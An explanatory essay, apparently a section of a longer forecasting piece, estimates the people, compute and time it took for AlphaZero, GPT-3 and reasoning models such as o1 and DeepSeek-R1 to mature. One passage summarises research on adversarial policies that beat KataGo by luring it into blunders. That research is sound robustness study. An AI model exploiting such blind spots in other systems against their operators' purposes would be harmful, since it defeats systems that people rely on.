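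AlphaGo Zero also learned Go in an unusual order. Human beginners soon learn to recognise *ladders*, sequences of captures that can run across the board, but the program mastered them only late in training.

The curve shows how fast the finished method learned, but people had spent over two years developing that method before the three-day run. The curve is still relevant to how much warning outsiders might get. Once the method worked, the program passed through the whole range of human ability in less than two days, inside one company. DeepMind submitted the paper in April 2017, and the public learned of the result when it was published in October.

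### Counting the people

The first AlphaGo paper has 20 authors, the AlphaGo Zero paper 17 and the AlphaZero paper 13. Together, the three papers have 28 different authors, eight of whom worked on all three. The contribution statements suggest that most of them were closely involved. Seventeen of the original 20 designed or built part of the system, and the other three managed, advised or helped write the paper. Seven people designed and implemented AlphaGo Zero's learning algorithm. One of them, Karen Simonyan, had earlier co-created the VGG image network. Fan Hui, the first professional to lose to AlphaGo, helped with testing and is also an author.

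Silver, interviewed by Hurley, recalled a core team that reached about 12 people at its largest, in the months before the match against Lee Sedol. If all 12 had worked full time from December 2014 to December 2017, the total would be

12 people × 3 years = 36 person-years

This is an upper bound for the core team, as long as it didn't grow after the match. The team was certainly smaller at the start. A more generous count treats everyone named on each paper as working full time since the previous milestone. That gives 20 people for 10 months, 17 for 24 months and 13 for 2 months, or about 53 person-years. This is surely too high, since it counts DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as full time. Counting only the eight people named on all three papers gives 24 person-years over the same period.

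A reasonable estimate is therefore a few dozen person-years. That is around the top of the range Byrnes gives for reaching superintelligence, and AlphaZero only played board games. Counting from the victory over Fan Hui instead would reduce the core team's figure to 26 person-years.

These numbers exclude the work the team inherited. Plaat calls AlphaGo the culmination of decades of research by many people. Go programmers had spent eight years improving tree search before the first move predictors appeared, and Silver himself had been publishing on computer Go since at least 2007. Google's engineers designed the TPUs and the software that ran thousands of them. Amateur and professional players supplied the 30 million positions on which AlphaGo first trained, and the AlexNet and ResNet teams supplied most of the network design. A group without all this would have needed many more than 36 person-years.

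### Counting the computation

Silver told the news agency AFP that AlphaGo Zero showed "algorithms matter much more" than data and computing power, as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*. This fairly describes the finished program, which played far better than AlphaGo Lee on a twelfth as many TPUs, but it is misleading about training. Even Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence praised DeepMind for training the system on four TPUs, although four was only the number it needed to play a match.

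According to published figures, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day training run, taking about 0.4 seconds per move. If a game lasted 150 moves, playing all of the games one at a time would have taken more than nine years. To finish in three days, the program must have played over a thousand games at once.

Silver and colleagues report that they used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to generate AlphaZero's games and 64 second-generation TPUs to update its network. Training took 34 hours for Go, 12 for shogi and 9 for chess.

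Estimates of AlphaZero's total training compute differ by a factor of several hundred. Epoch AI lists 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, while multiplying the chips' peak speed by the running time gives almost 10²³ operations, apparently because the first figure leaves out self-play.

One can check this by calculating how much compute went into updating the network alone. AlphaZero's Go run had 700,000 training steps with 4,096 positions in each, or 2.9 billion positions. Erben and colleagues estimate that training AlphaGo Zero's network took about 10¹¹ FLOP per position. That figure fits the 40-block version, and AlphaZero's network was about half that size. At 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per position, the updates took 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, close to Epoch's number. An estimate based on the hardware supports the same conclusion. Sixty-four second-generation TPUs, each with a peak of 45 trillion operations per second, would perform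 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations in 34 hours at 30% utilisation.

Self-play took much more computation. Halving both the size of AlphaGo Zero's network and the number of simulations reduces the computation needed to choose a move from 5.4 × 10¹³ to about 1.35 × 10¹³ operations. The 21 million games of Go contained roughly 3 billion moves, again assuming about 150 per game.

| What the estimate covers | Operations |
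|---|---|
| Updating the network, Go only | 1.1–1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Self-play, Go only, from the size of the network | about 4 × 10²² |
| Self-play, Go only, 5,000 chips at peak speed | 5.6 × 10²² |
| Self-play, all three games, 5,000 chips at peak speed | 9 × 10²² |

The last two rows are upper limits, because chips rarely run at their peak speed. They are also not strictly FLOP, because first-generation TPUs multiply 8-bit integers instead of floating-point numbers, but that hardly matters for measuring how much computation the method needed. Erben and colleagues' reasons for counting AlphaGo Zero's games apply here too, so about 4 × 10²² is the better figure for Go.

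Counting self-play changes the direction of the trend. Epoch AI lists 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP for AlphaGo Fan and 1.9 × 10²¹ for AlphaGo Lee, and its table suggests that AlphaZero needed only a seventeenth of AlphaGo Lee's compute. With self-play included, AlphaZero used about twenty times the listed figure for AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run used even more. Its 29 million games come to over 2 × 10²³ operations, not far below the 3.1 × 10²³ that Epoch lists for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

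If the figure for AlphaGo Fan is roughly complete, training compute rose about 600-fold in two years. At the usual pace of one doubling every six months, it would have risen 16-fold. The increase from AlexNet to ResNet was 21-fold over a longer period. The compute totals exclude failed experiments and the preliminary runs the team used to tune the search.

DeepMind's small team could test its ideas on thousands of chips that almost nobody else had. The method may not have needed all of this hardware, since open-source programs such as KataGo later reached superhuman strength with far less. But in 2017, a dozen equally talented people without Google's data centres could have had the same idea and been unable to show that it worked.

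### How mature AlphaZero was

AlphaZero was not the strongest Go program DeepMind had built. DeepMind compared it only with the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero and did not repeat the 40-day run. AlphaZero is still the best endpoint because it is the version others copied. Researchers now describe Go programs as having "AlphaZero-style" training, and Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, traces AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves mathematical statements, to AlphaZero's combination of search and reinforcement learning. Another possible endpoint is MuZero, which DeepMind presented in November 2019. It learns to predict the consequences of its moves without being given the rules, and it also plays Atari video games. Choosing MuZero would make the period five years instead of three.

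AlphaGo's method was standard, but it still had a serious fault. Lee Sedol exposed it in the fourth game of their match, when an unexpected move led the program into a run of bad play. According to Hurley, the team cancelled the next day's plans to look for a bug, but the code was working as intended and the program had misjudged the position.

Much stronger successors had similar blind spots. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. These attackers won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and training them took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. They won by luring it into blunders, and were otherwise so weak that amateurs could beat them. Human experts learned to use the same strategy, which also worked against other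 superhuman programs. Giving KataGo more time to search reduced the weakness, but neither that nor further training against the attack removed it.

Self-play doesn't reliably prevent this, because the program's equally strong opponent has the same blind spots and seldom exploits them. The training games therefore contain few examples to learn from. Ratings don't reveal the problem either, because they measure results against opponents who are trying to play well.

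AlphaZero was therefore mature in the sense that other people could adopt its method and expect superhuman results against ordinary opponents. More than five years later, programs of this kind were still unreliable against someone who set out to find their weaknesses. Reaching great strength at Go took three years, and forecasts for systems that must also withstand deliberate attack should allow more time.

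## How did the transformer become GPT-3 in three years?

Language models took about as long as Go programs to reach a standard form, but the work needed more people and money over time. In June 2017, eight researchers at Google presented the transformer as a way to translate sentences (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017, *Attention Is All You Need*). In May 2020, 31 people at the AI company OpenAI presented GPT-3, a much larger transformer that could translate, answer trivia questions and write plausible news articles after reading a few examples (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). GPT-3 used roughly 14,000 times as much training compute as the original transformer, yet most of its design dates from 2017.

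### Attention in place of recurrence

Before the transformer, the leading translation programs were mostly *recurrent networks*, which read a sentence one token at a time. After each token, the network updates a list of numbers that summarises everything up to that point:

*h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

Here *x*ₜ is the current token, *h*ₜ₋₁ is the summary before it, *h*ₜ is the summary after it, and *f* is the network's calculation. The network can't compute the hundredth summary until it has the ninety-ninth. A GPU is fast because it does thousands of calculations at once, and computing the summaries one after another leaves much of that capacity idle. Engineers can process several sentences at the same time, but memory limits how many.

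The transformer has no such chain. It turns each token into three lists of numbers, called a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. To update a token, it multiplies that token's query by every token's key, number by number, and adds up the products, which gives one score for each token in the text. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, then uses the weights to average the values. For all the tokens together, this is

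Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ ÷ √*d*) *V*

*Q*, *K* and *V* are tables holding every token's query, key and value, and *d* is the length of each key. Dividing by √*d* stops the scores from growing too large when keys are long. *Softmax* converts the scores to weights. With three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%, so the updated token draws mostly on the first token's value. In one example from Vaswani and colleagues' trained network, the word "its" apparently draws on the noun it stands for.

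None of these scores depends on another token's result, so a GPU can compute them all at once. A network that predicts text also needs a mask, which sets the weights on later tokens to zero so that they can't affect the prediction. It can then be trained to predict every token of a 1,000-token passage in a single pass. This only helps in training, because the finished model still has to generate each token before it can predict the next.

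Comparing every token with every other takes a lot of computation for long texts, since doubling the length quadruples the number of pairs, but little for single sentences. With 100 tokens and 1,024 numbers per token, an attention layer needs about a tenth of the arithmetic of a recurrent one.

Translation researchers had been adding attention to recurrent networks since 2014. Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the transformer's eight inventors, proposed dropping the recurrence. The team also reused residual connections and dropout from image-recognition networks.

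### Eight people and eight chips

Vaswani and colleagues trained their transformers on one machine with eight GPUs. The small version took 12 hours to train, and the large one, with 213 million parameters, took three and a half days. They measured quality with BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a program's output matches human translations. The large transformer scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation. The previous best was 26.36, from an ensemble of convolutional networks that used more than three times as much compute.

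The English-to-French result is less clear. The paper's abstract and results table give a score of 41.8, which narrowly beats the earlier record of 41.29 with about a fiftieth of the compute, but one passage gives 41.0, which would fall just short. The German result is enough to date the first working demonstration to June 2017, since the new method performed better than its rivals and used less compute.

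A note in the paper describes what each of its eight authors did. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models, Noam Shazeer proposed the scaled form of attention in the formula above, and Niki Parmar tested "countless" variants. Llion Jones wrote the first codebase, and Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez replaced it with a faster one, which the team published. None of the eight co-wrote the GPT-3 paper.

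### From translation to ordinary text

A translation program learns from sentences that people have already translated, which are in limited supply. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (June 2018), Radford, Narasimhan and two OpenAI colleagues used ordinary books instead. They first *pre-trained* a 12-layer transformer, now known as GPT-1, to predict the next token in over 7,000 unpublished books. They then *fine-tuned* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of labelled examples for one task.

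Other researchers had already tried this two-stage method with recurrent networks. With a transformer, the method set records on 9 of 12 language tasks and raised accuracy at choosing the right ending for a short story from 77.6% to 86.5%. Pre-training took a month on eight GPUs. OpenAI put the compute at 0.96 petaflop/s-days, or about 8.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day. The company noted that it had used only one machine and about five gigabytes of text, and it expected more hardware and text to help.

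Google overtook GPT-1 four months later. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) hid 15% of the tokens in each passage and trained a transformer to guess them from the words on both sides, whereas GPT-1 used only the words to the left. Their smaller model, made the same size as GPT-1 for comparison, averaged 79.6 on a standard set of language tasks, against GPT-1's 75.1. Their larger model, with 340 million parameters, averaged 82.1 after four days of training on 64 TPU chips.

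Brown and colleagues later estimated the larger model's training compute at 5.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, assuming 250 billion training tokens. But Devlin and colleagues report a million steps of 128,000 tokens each, or about half as many tokens in total, which implies roughly 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

BERT, like GPT-1, needed separate fine-tuning for every task. OpenAI tried to remove that step with GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Radford, Wu and four colleagues presented it in February 2019 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They reasoned that web pages already contain examples of many tasks, such as a French phrase followed by its English translation, so a model that predicts web text well enough should learn those tasks too.

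To get text of reasonable quality for GPT-2, OpenAI collected pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, keeping only links with at least three points from other users. This produced 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) calls GPT-2 "a direct scale-up of GPT", and the design barely changed. OpenAI moved one normalisation step, adjusted the starting weights, enlarged the vocabulary and doubled the length of text the model could take in, to 1,024 tokens.

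Without fine-tuning, GPT-2 set records on seven of eight datasets that test how well a model predicts text. It matched or beat three of four older systems at answering questions about a passage, although those systems had trained on more than 127,000 examples. It could write several coherent paragraphs, though a good sample usually took a few tries. On most practical tasks, it was still far behind specialised systems.

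### Predicting the gains from scale

GPT-1 and GPT-2 suggested that larger models would be better, but not by how much. Ten researchers, all of whom later worked on GPT-3, measured this in January 2020. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many transformers, the largest about the size of GPT-2, and recorded each one's loss. A language model's loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. When text and training time are plentiful, they found that

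*L* = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ *N*)^0.076

where *L* is the loss and *N* is the number of parameters, leaving out those that only store the vocabulary and token positions. Doubling *N* cuts the loss by about 5%. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters the formula gives a loss of 2.30, and for one with 175 billion it gives 1.60. In terms of probability, the larger model would typically give the correct next token about 20% instead of 10%.

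The loss fell in a similar way with more data and with more compute. Tenfold more compute, used as efficiently as possible, lowered it by about 11%. The network's shape hardly mattered. A wide network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of one shaped like GPT-2, which had 48 layers. Tuning depth and width would therefore gain little, and a team with money could reasonably spend it on a larger network.

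Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into more parameters and relatively little into more text. The proportions turned out to be wrong. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) recommends at least 4.3 trillion tokens for a model of GPT-3's size, and GPT-3 trained on 300 billion. But although GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many parameters as any model in their study, the loss stayed close to their predicted trend over a further hundredfold increase in compute.

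No one could use the formula to predict which tasks a model with a loss of 1.60 could do, so OpenAI had to train the model to find out.

### What GPT-3 could do

GPT-3's main advance was *few-shot learning*. A user writes some solved examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. The table compares GPT-3 with GPT-2, which was given no examples.

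| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the last word of a passage | 63.2% | 76.2% | 86.4% |
| Answering questions about a passage (score out of 100) | 55 | 81.5 | 85.0 |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 4% | 14.6% | 29.9% |

On another trivia test, GPT-3 scored 71.2% when given examples, beating systems trained specifically for such questions. It could also add three-digit numbers and correctly use a made-up word after being given its definition once. People found it hard to tell its news articles from those written by humans.

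Small specialised models still beat GPT-3 at some tasks. On reading-comprehension questions from Chinese high-school English exams, GPT-3 scored 46.8%, while GPT-1 had scored 57.4% two years earlier after fine-tuning on that kind of question. GPT-3 had used nearly 4,000 times as much compute, which made it able to attempt almost any language task on request.

### What the team invented and what it built

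Brown and colleagues describe their method for GPT-3 as GPT-2's with "relatively straightforward scaling up". Their only notable change to the architecture was in alternate layers, which used a form of attention that needs less compute because each token draws only on nearby tokens. Rewon Child and Scott Gray, two of Brown's co-authors, had developed this earlier. The scaling laws and the systematic study of few-shot learning were new, but most of the other work was engineering.

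GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of text were too little for a model this size, so the team turned to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Radford and colleagues had avoided it for GPT-2 because so much of it was unintelligible. The GPT-3 team trained a classifier to recognize pages that resembled curated text, such as GPT-2's training data, kept mostly the pages it rated highly, and removed near-duplicates. This reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. They then added books, Wikipedia and a larger collection of pages linked from Reddit, and sampled the better sources more often.

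GPT-3 also did not fit on one chip. Its 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the GPUs the team used held at most 32. Training needs several times more memory than that for intermediate results. The engineers split individual matrix multiplications across chips and put different layers on different chips, so thousands of GPUs had to exchange results constantly without delaying one another. Seven people wrote the large-scale model and training code. Six others worked on making OpenAI's clusters run the largest models efficiently, and Gray wrote fast low-level code for the GPUs.

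This was hard enough that researchers kept working on it afterwards. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) presents a better way to combine these methods and estimates that training a model of GPT-3's size would take 34 days on 1,024 newer GPUs.

The team also needed a very large cluster, which Microsoft provided. Epoch AI lists 10,000 chips for GPT-3. If all of them ran at 20–30% of their peak speed, the final run took between ten days and two weeks. The single machine that trained the large transformer in 2017 would have needed about 130 years for the same run.

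OpenAI did not publish the cost of training GPT-3, but GPT-2 provides a basis for a rough estimate. Willison (2026) quotes figures showing that GPT-2 took a week to train on 32 TPU chips and cost about $43,000. Brown and colleagues put GPT-2's training compute at "tens of petaflop/s-days", compared with about 3,600 for GPT-3. If "tens" means 20 to 50, GPT-3 would have cost $3–8 million at the same price per operation. This estimate covers only the final training run. A university group could perhaps have found $43,000, but would hardly have found several million.

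The model was also too expensive to retrain when the team found a mistake. They had tried to remove test questions from the training text, but a bug had left some in. Instead of retraining, they measured the effect on each test and dropped several tests from the paper.

### Compute and people

The table gives the developers' own figures where they exist.

| System | Date | Authors | Parameters | Training text | Compute (FLOP) |
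|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, large | June 2017 | 8, Google | 213 million | 4.5 million sentence pairs (German), 36 million (French) | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 4, OpenAI | 117 million | over 7,000 books | 8.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| BERT, large | October 2018 | 4, Google | 340 million | 3.3 billion words | 2.6–5.3 × 10²⁰ |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 6, OpenAI | 1.5 billion | 8 million web pages | roughly 2–4 × 10²¹ |
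| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 31, OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens | 3.14 × 10²³ |

From the first row to the last, compute rose by a factor of

3.14 × 10²³ ÷ 2.3 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 14,000

The true ratio may be higher. Vaswani and colleagues estimated training compute from their hardware and assumed it ran at close to peak speed, which probably overstates the total. Brown and colleagues calculated theirs from the number of parameters and training tokens. That method gives about 10¹⁹ FLOP for the 2017 transformer, and so a ratio of around 30,000.

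Even a 14,000-fold increase in training compute over 35 months means that compute doubled every two and a half months, compared with the usual six. But the original transformer used unusually little compute for 2017, and OpenAI was largely bringing language models up to a scale that DeepMind had already reached with AlphaGo Zero.

Under the same generous author count used for Go, the OpenAI papers took 4 people 12 months, 6 people 8 months and 31 people 15 months. That totals about 47 person-years, close to the 53 for AlphaZero. Over four-fifths of that total came between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

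This estimate is surely too high for the named authors, since several of them contributed only an evaluation or a policy analysis. But it leaves out OpenAI's infrastructure and supercomputing teams, whom the paper thanks as a whole, everyone at Microsoft who built the cluster, and Google's work on the transformer and BERT. The total could easily be twice as large, but nobody outside the companies can say.

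*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that a participant at a workshop on GPT-3 compared models like it to particle accelerators, which need many people with different skills to run. The comparison fits GPT-3 but not GPT-1, which four people trained on one machine.

### Stopping the clock later

GPT-3 is a reasonable endpoint because it established the form that later language models share, a very large transformer trained on general text and instructed through its prompt. But most people first used such a model through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives, so it might respond to a question with a list of further questions. To make ChatGPT answer, OpenAI added *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rank a model's responses and further training makes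 the preferred kinds more likely. If that step counts as part of the mature form, the transformer took nearly five and a half years to mature instead of three.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, five years and nine months after the transformer. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirms that GPT-4 is a transformer with the same kind of feedback training, but withholds its size, hardware and compute, citing competition and safety. Epoch AI's very rough estimate is that training used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 25,000 chips. That would be about 67 times GPT-3's compute and 900,000 times the 2017 transformer's.

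The report credits about 280 people, roughly nine times the number of GPT-3's authors. The two lists aren't strictly comparable, because a company that sells a product to millions of people credits many who had no part in training the model. Research staff therefore probably grew less than ninefold, but no plausible correction would bring the 280 down to a dozen.

The author lists on DeepMind's Go papers got shorter as it simplified its program, partly because the training was easy to divide among chips. AlphaZero's network was small enough to play on four chips, so thousands of chips could generate separate games with little coordination, and those games were all the data it needed. GPT-3's developers had to collect and clean data from the web and make thousands of chips work together on one network. Both projects used enormous amounts of computation, but a small team could manage it far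 more easily in Go.

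## How fast have reasoning models matured since 2024?

GPT-3 and its successors normally started answering a question immediately, however hard it was. A *reasoning model* is a language model that writes out its working at length before it answers, as a result of further training by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Researchers call this working a *chain of thought*.

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports results on the 2024 AIME, an American contest for strong high-school mathematicians. GPT-4o, an earlier model without reasoning training, solved about 10% of the problems. The version of o1 released that day, o1-preview, solved 45%, and the full o1 solved 74%. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek matched o1 with its own model and published the method. Image recognition,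 Go and language models each took about three years to mature, so reasoning models seem to have matured several times faster.

### One training step

OpenAI has not explained in any detail how it trained o1, but *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains in detail how DeepSeek trained its own model. The company started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model that had only learned to predict text. Each training step used 32 questions from subjects such as mathematics and programming.

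The model writes 16 answers to each question, all beginning with a chain of thought. The answers differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. A simple program then checks each final answer against the known solution, or runs the model's code on tests. The model earns rewards for correct answers and for following the required layout, whether or not its reasoning was sound.

The next calculation compares each answer with the other 15:

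*A* = (*r* − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Here *r* is the answer's reward and *A* is its *advantage*, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and ignore the reward for layout. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 are right, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

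Training then adjusts the parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A cap limits how much any one answer can change the model in a single step, and a small penalty helps keep the model close to a recent copy of itself. Earlier methods usually needed a second network, about as large as the model, to predict how well each answer would turn out. Comparing answers within a group instead saves a lot of memory and computation.

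DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. Each training step took a little over a minute on average on 512 GPUs. After 10,400 steps and about 5.3 million answers, the model's score on the AIME had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers had also grown much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" appeared five to seven times as often.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added rounds of fine-tuning on readable examples and more reinforcement learning. This extra training raised the AIME score only to 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1. But it raised the score on a test of general instructions from 24.7% to 87.6%, so most of the later work went into making the model pleasant to use.

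### Where to start the clock

The techniques behind o1 predate it. In 2022 researchers found that language models solved more problems if the prompt included worked examples, or just the words "Let's think step by step". The same year, a group from Stanford and Google presented STaR, a method in which a model writes out its reasoning and is then fine-tuned on the attempts that reach the right answer. In 2023 OpenAI published work on *process supervision*, in which people mark each step of a solution as right or wrong, and a second model learns to do the marking.

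Each of these helped, but none gave a general-purpose model a lead like o1's. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* calls o1-preview the first to show big gains over the previous best models. That fits the definition of a first working demonstration, so the count starts in September 2024. Counting from the prompting work of early 2022 would put R1 three years after the start, about the same as the older cases.

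Counting from September also leaves out earlier work. OpenAI had reportedly been developing reasoning models since 2023, according to Epoch AI. The AlexNet paper came out a few months after there was a result worth publishing, and other people then did much of the improving in public. OpenAI did at least part of the improving before anyone outside the company had seen the method, so o1 was more mature at release than AlexNet was.

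### From contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis

| Result | Date | Months since o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 |
| OpenAI's o3 | April 2025 | 7 |
| Gold-level scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad | July 2025 | 10 |
| OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem | September 2026 | 24 |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | 26 |

R1 is the best endpoint by the test used for AlphaZero, because it is the version whose method others could copy. But it is a weak endpoint because R1 did no better than o1 overall, so the four months mostly measure how long a rival took to catch up rather than how long the method took to develop. Counting from OpenAI's reported start in 2023 gives between one and two years, which is still faster than the older cases, but by less than a factor of nine.

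The same general approach later reached gold level at the Olympiad, where contestants get six problems over two days. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* explains that each problem calls for a proof several pages long. A program can't check such a proof by comparing one number with another, so R1's kind of reward doesn't apply directly. OpenAI's model solved five of the six problems, for 35 points out of 42, according to the company's statement quoted by Willison. OpenAI had not entered officially, and three former medallists graded each proof. Google's Gemini also reached gold level, and the Olympiad's coordinators graded its answers.

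OpenAI's team discussed the result in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Two months before the contest, one of their colleagues had put the chance of gold below one in three. The interviewer asked whether AI would be solving Millennium Prize problems a year later. There are seven, each with a million-dollar prize, and mathematicians had solved only one. Alex Wei, who led the work, thought they were "still very far away". He reasoned that an Olympiad problem takes a gifted student an hour and a half, a research problem takes about 1,500 hours, and the Millennium problems had occupied whole fields for lifetimes.

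OpenAI released a solution to another, on the equations of fluid flow, about fourteen months later. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes can differ from a simple estimate. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs and announced the next day that it was valid.

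AI took 26 months to get from high-school contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. Wei worked at one of the leading laboratories and had just beaten his colleagues' expectations, but still badly underestimated the pace. The proof was joint work, however. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The Claude of 2026 also differed from o1 in much more than its reasoning training, so the 26 months measure the progress of the whole field.

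### Small teams on top of large ones

R1's paper lists a small core team of 18 people and more than 170 other contributors. Two of the core team created R1-Zero, one proposed the group comparison, and six built the software that ran the training. If all 18 had started the day o1-preview came out, they would have put in about 6 person-years by R1's release. The true figure could be larger, because the company had published the group comparison in an earlier paper and was already using a prototype of R1 to help train DeepSeek-V3.

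OpenAI's Olympiad effort was even smaller. Wei told Sequoia Capital that the core team was three people, that the final push took a couple of months, and that the ideas had begun to come together about six months earlier.

3 people × 2 months = 0.5 person-years

Even if all three had worked on it for the full six months, the total would be 1.5 person-years. Noam Brown, another of the three, recalled that he and Wei had each spent years on programs for a single game. This time they used general methods that OpenAI could apply to its other models, and they could use the company's other models and tools. Wei said the result would have been impossible without the people who worked on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the systems for running the models.

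DeepSeek's accounts make it possible to put a price on that kind of help. Guo and colleagues report 147,000 GPU-hours for R1, including the R1-Zero run and the creation of training examples. At $2 per hour, this comes to $294,000. Epoch AI had estimated about $1 million for the reinforcement learning alone. It puts the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3 at about $6 million, or 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the GPUs ran at 30% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, R1's own training took

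147,000 × 3,600 × 0.3 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP

This is about 5% of the compute for the base model, and half of what OpenAI needed for GPT-3. Neither figure includes failed experiments, trials on a smaller model, or salaries.

The method could not have worked without expensive pretraining. AlphaGo Zero could begin with random moves because every game has a winner, which gave the program a result to learn from. A language model with random parameters would get all 16 answers wrong on every question, so it would have no useful signal to learn from. DeepSeek-V3-Base could already solve 15.6% of the AIME problems. Guo and colleagues attribute this ability to the large amount of mathematics and code in its 14.8 trillion tokens of training text, which let it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. They add that some web pages in that text contained answers written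 by OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek may have indirectly benefited from OpenAI's work.

These numbers therefore give limited support to a forecast that a small team could bring a *new* paradigm to maturity. Three people finished the Olympiad system in a few months because hundreds of others had built its underlying model. If a new paradigm could not reuse a pretrained language model, the team would have to build an equivalent, unless the paradigm did not need one.

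### How quickly others followed

OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's chain of thought, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Outsiders had to guess at the method, and *o1 a technical primer* works through four hypotheses. But OpenAI had already revealed in its announcement that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked, and that results kept improving with more training and more thinking time.

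Three companies released reasoning models within five and a half months of o1-preview's release. Epoch AI's database dates DeepSeek-R1 to 20 January 2025, a Google reasoning model to 21 January and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 24 February. Some of these companies had probably been working on reasoning models before o1-preview came out.

Later companies could copy more directly by fine-tuning their models on reasoning written by someone else's model. The table compares the cost of the reinforcement learning that followed with the cost of pretraining. R1's figure also includes the cost of a little fine-tuning data.

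| Model | Copied reasoning from | Compute (FLOP) | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | no other reasoning model named | 1.6 × 10²³ | about 5% |
| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | DeepSeek-R1 | about 10²³ | under 1% |
| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | OpenAI's o3-mini | under 10²⁰ | under 0.01% |

Nvidia's model scored about as well as R1 and o1. It is less clear whether followers also spend less on experiments. Epoch AI's spending estimates fit that idea for MiniMax but not for Z.ai, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

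Releasing a reasoning model was easier than getting the full benefit from the method. In a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist compared the companies' progress and found that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, well after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning gave both companies the same one-off boost, and that Anthropic got it later. The more common explanation for Anthropic's speed-up is that AI had started to help with the research. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic took about a year longer than OpenAI to master a publicly known method.

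### New ideas or more compute

The first jump came mostly from a new idea. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about ten times as much pretraining to match o1 on tests of mathematics and science. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute. The estimate is imprecise, with individual results for similar models ranging from 1 to 100 times as much. For Claude, about half of the gain came from the training and half from letting the trained model think for longer, which makes every answer more expensive.

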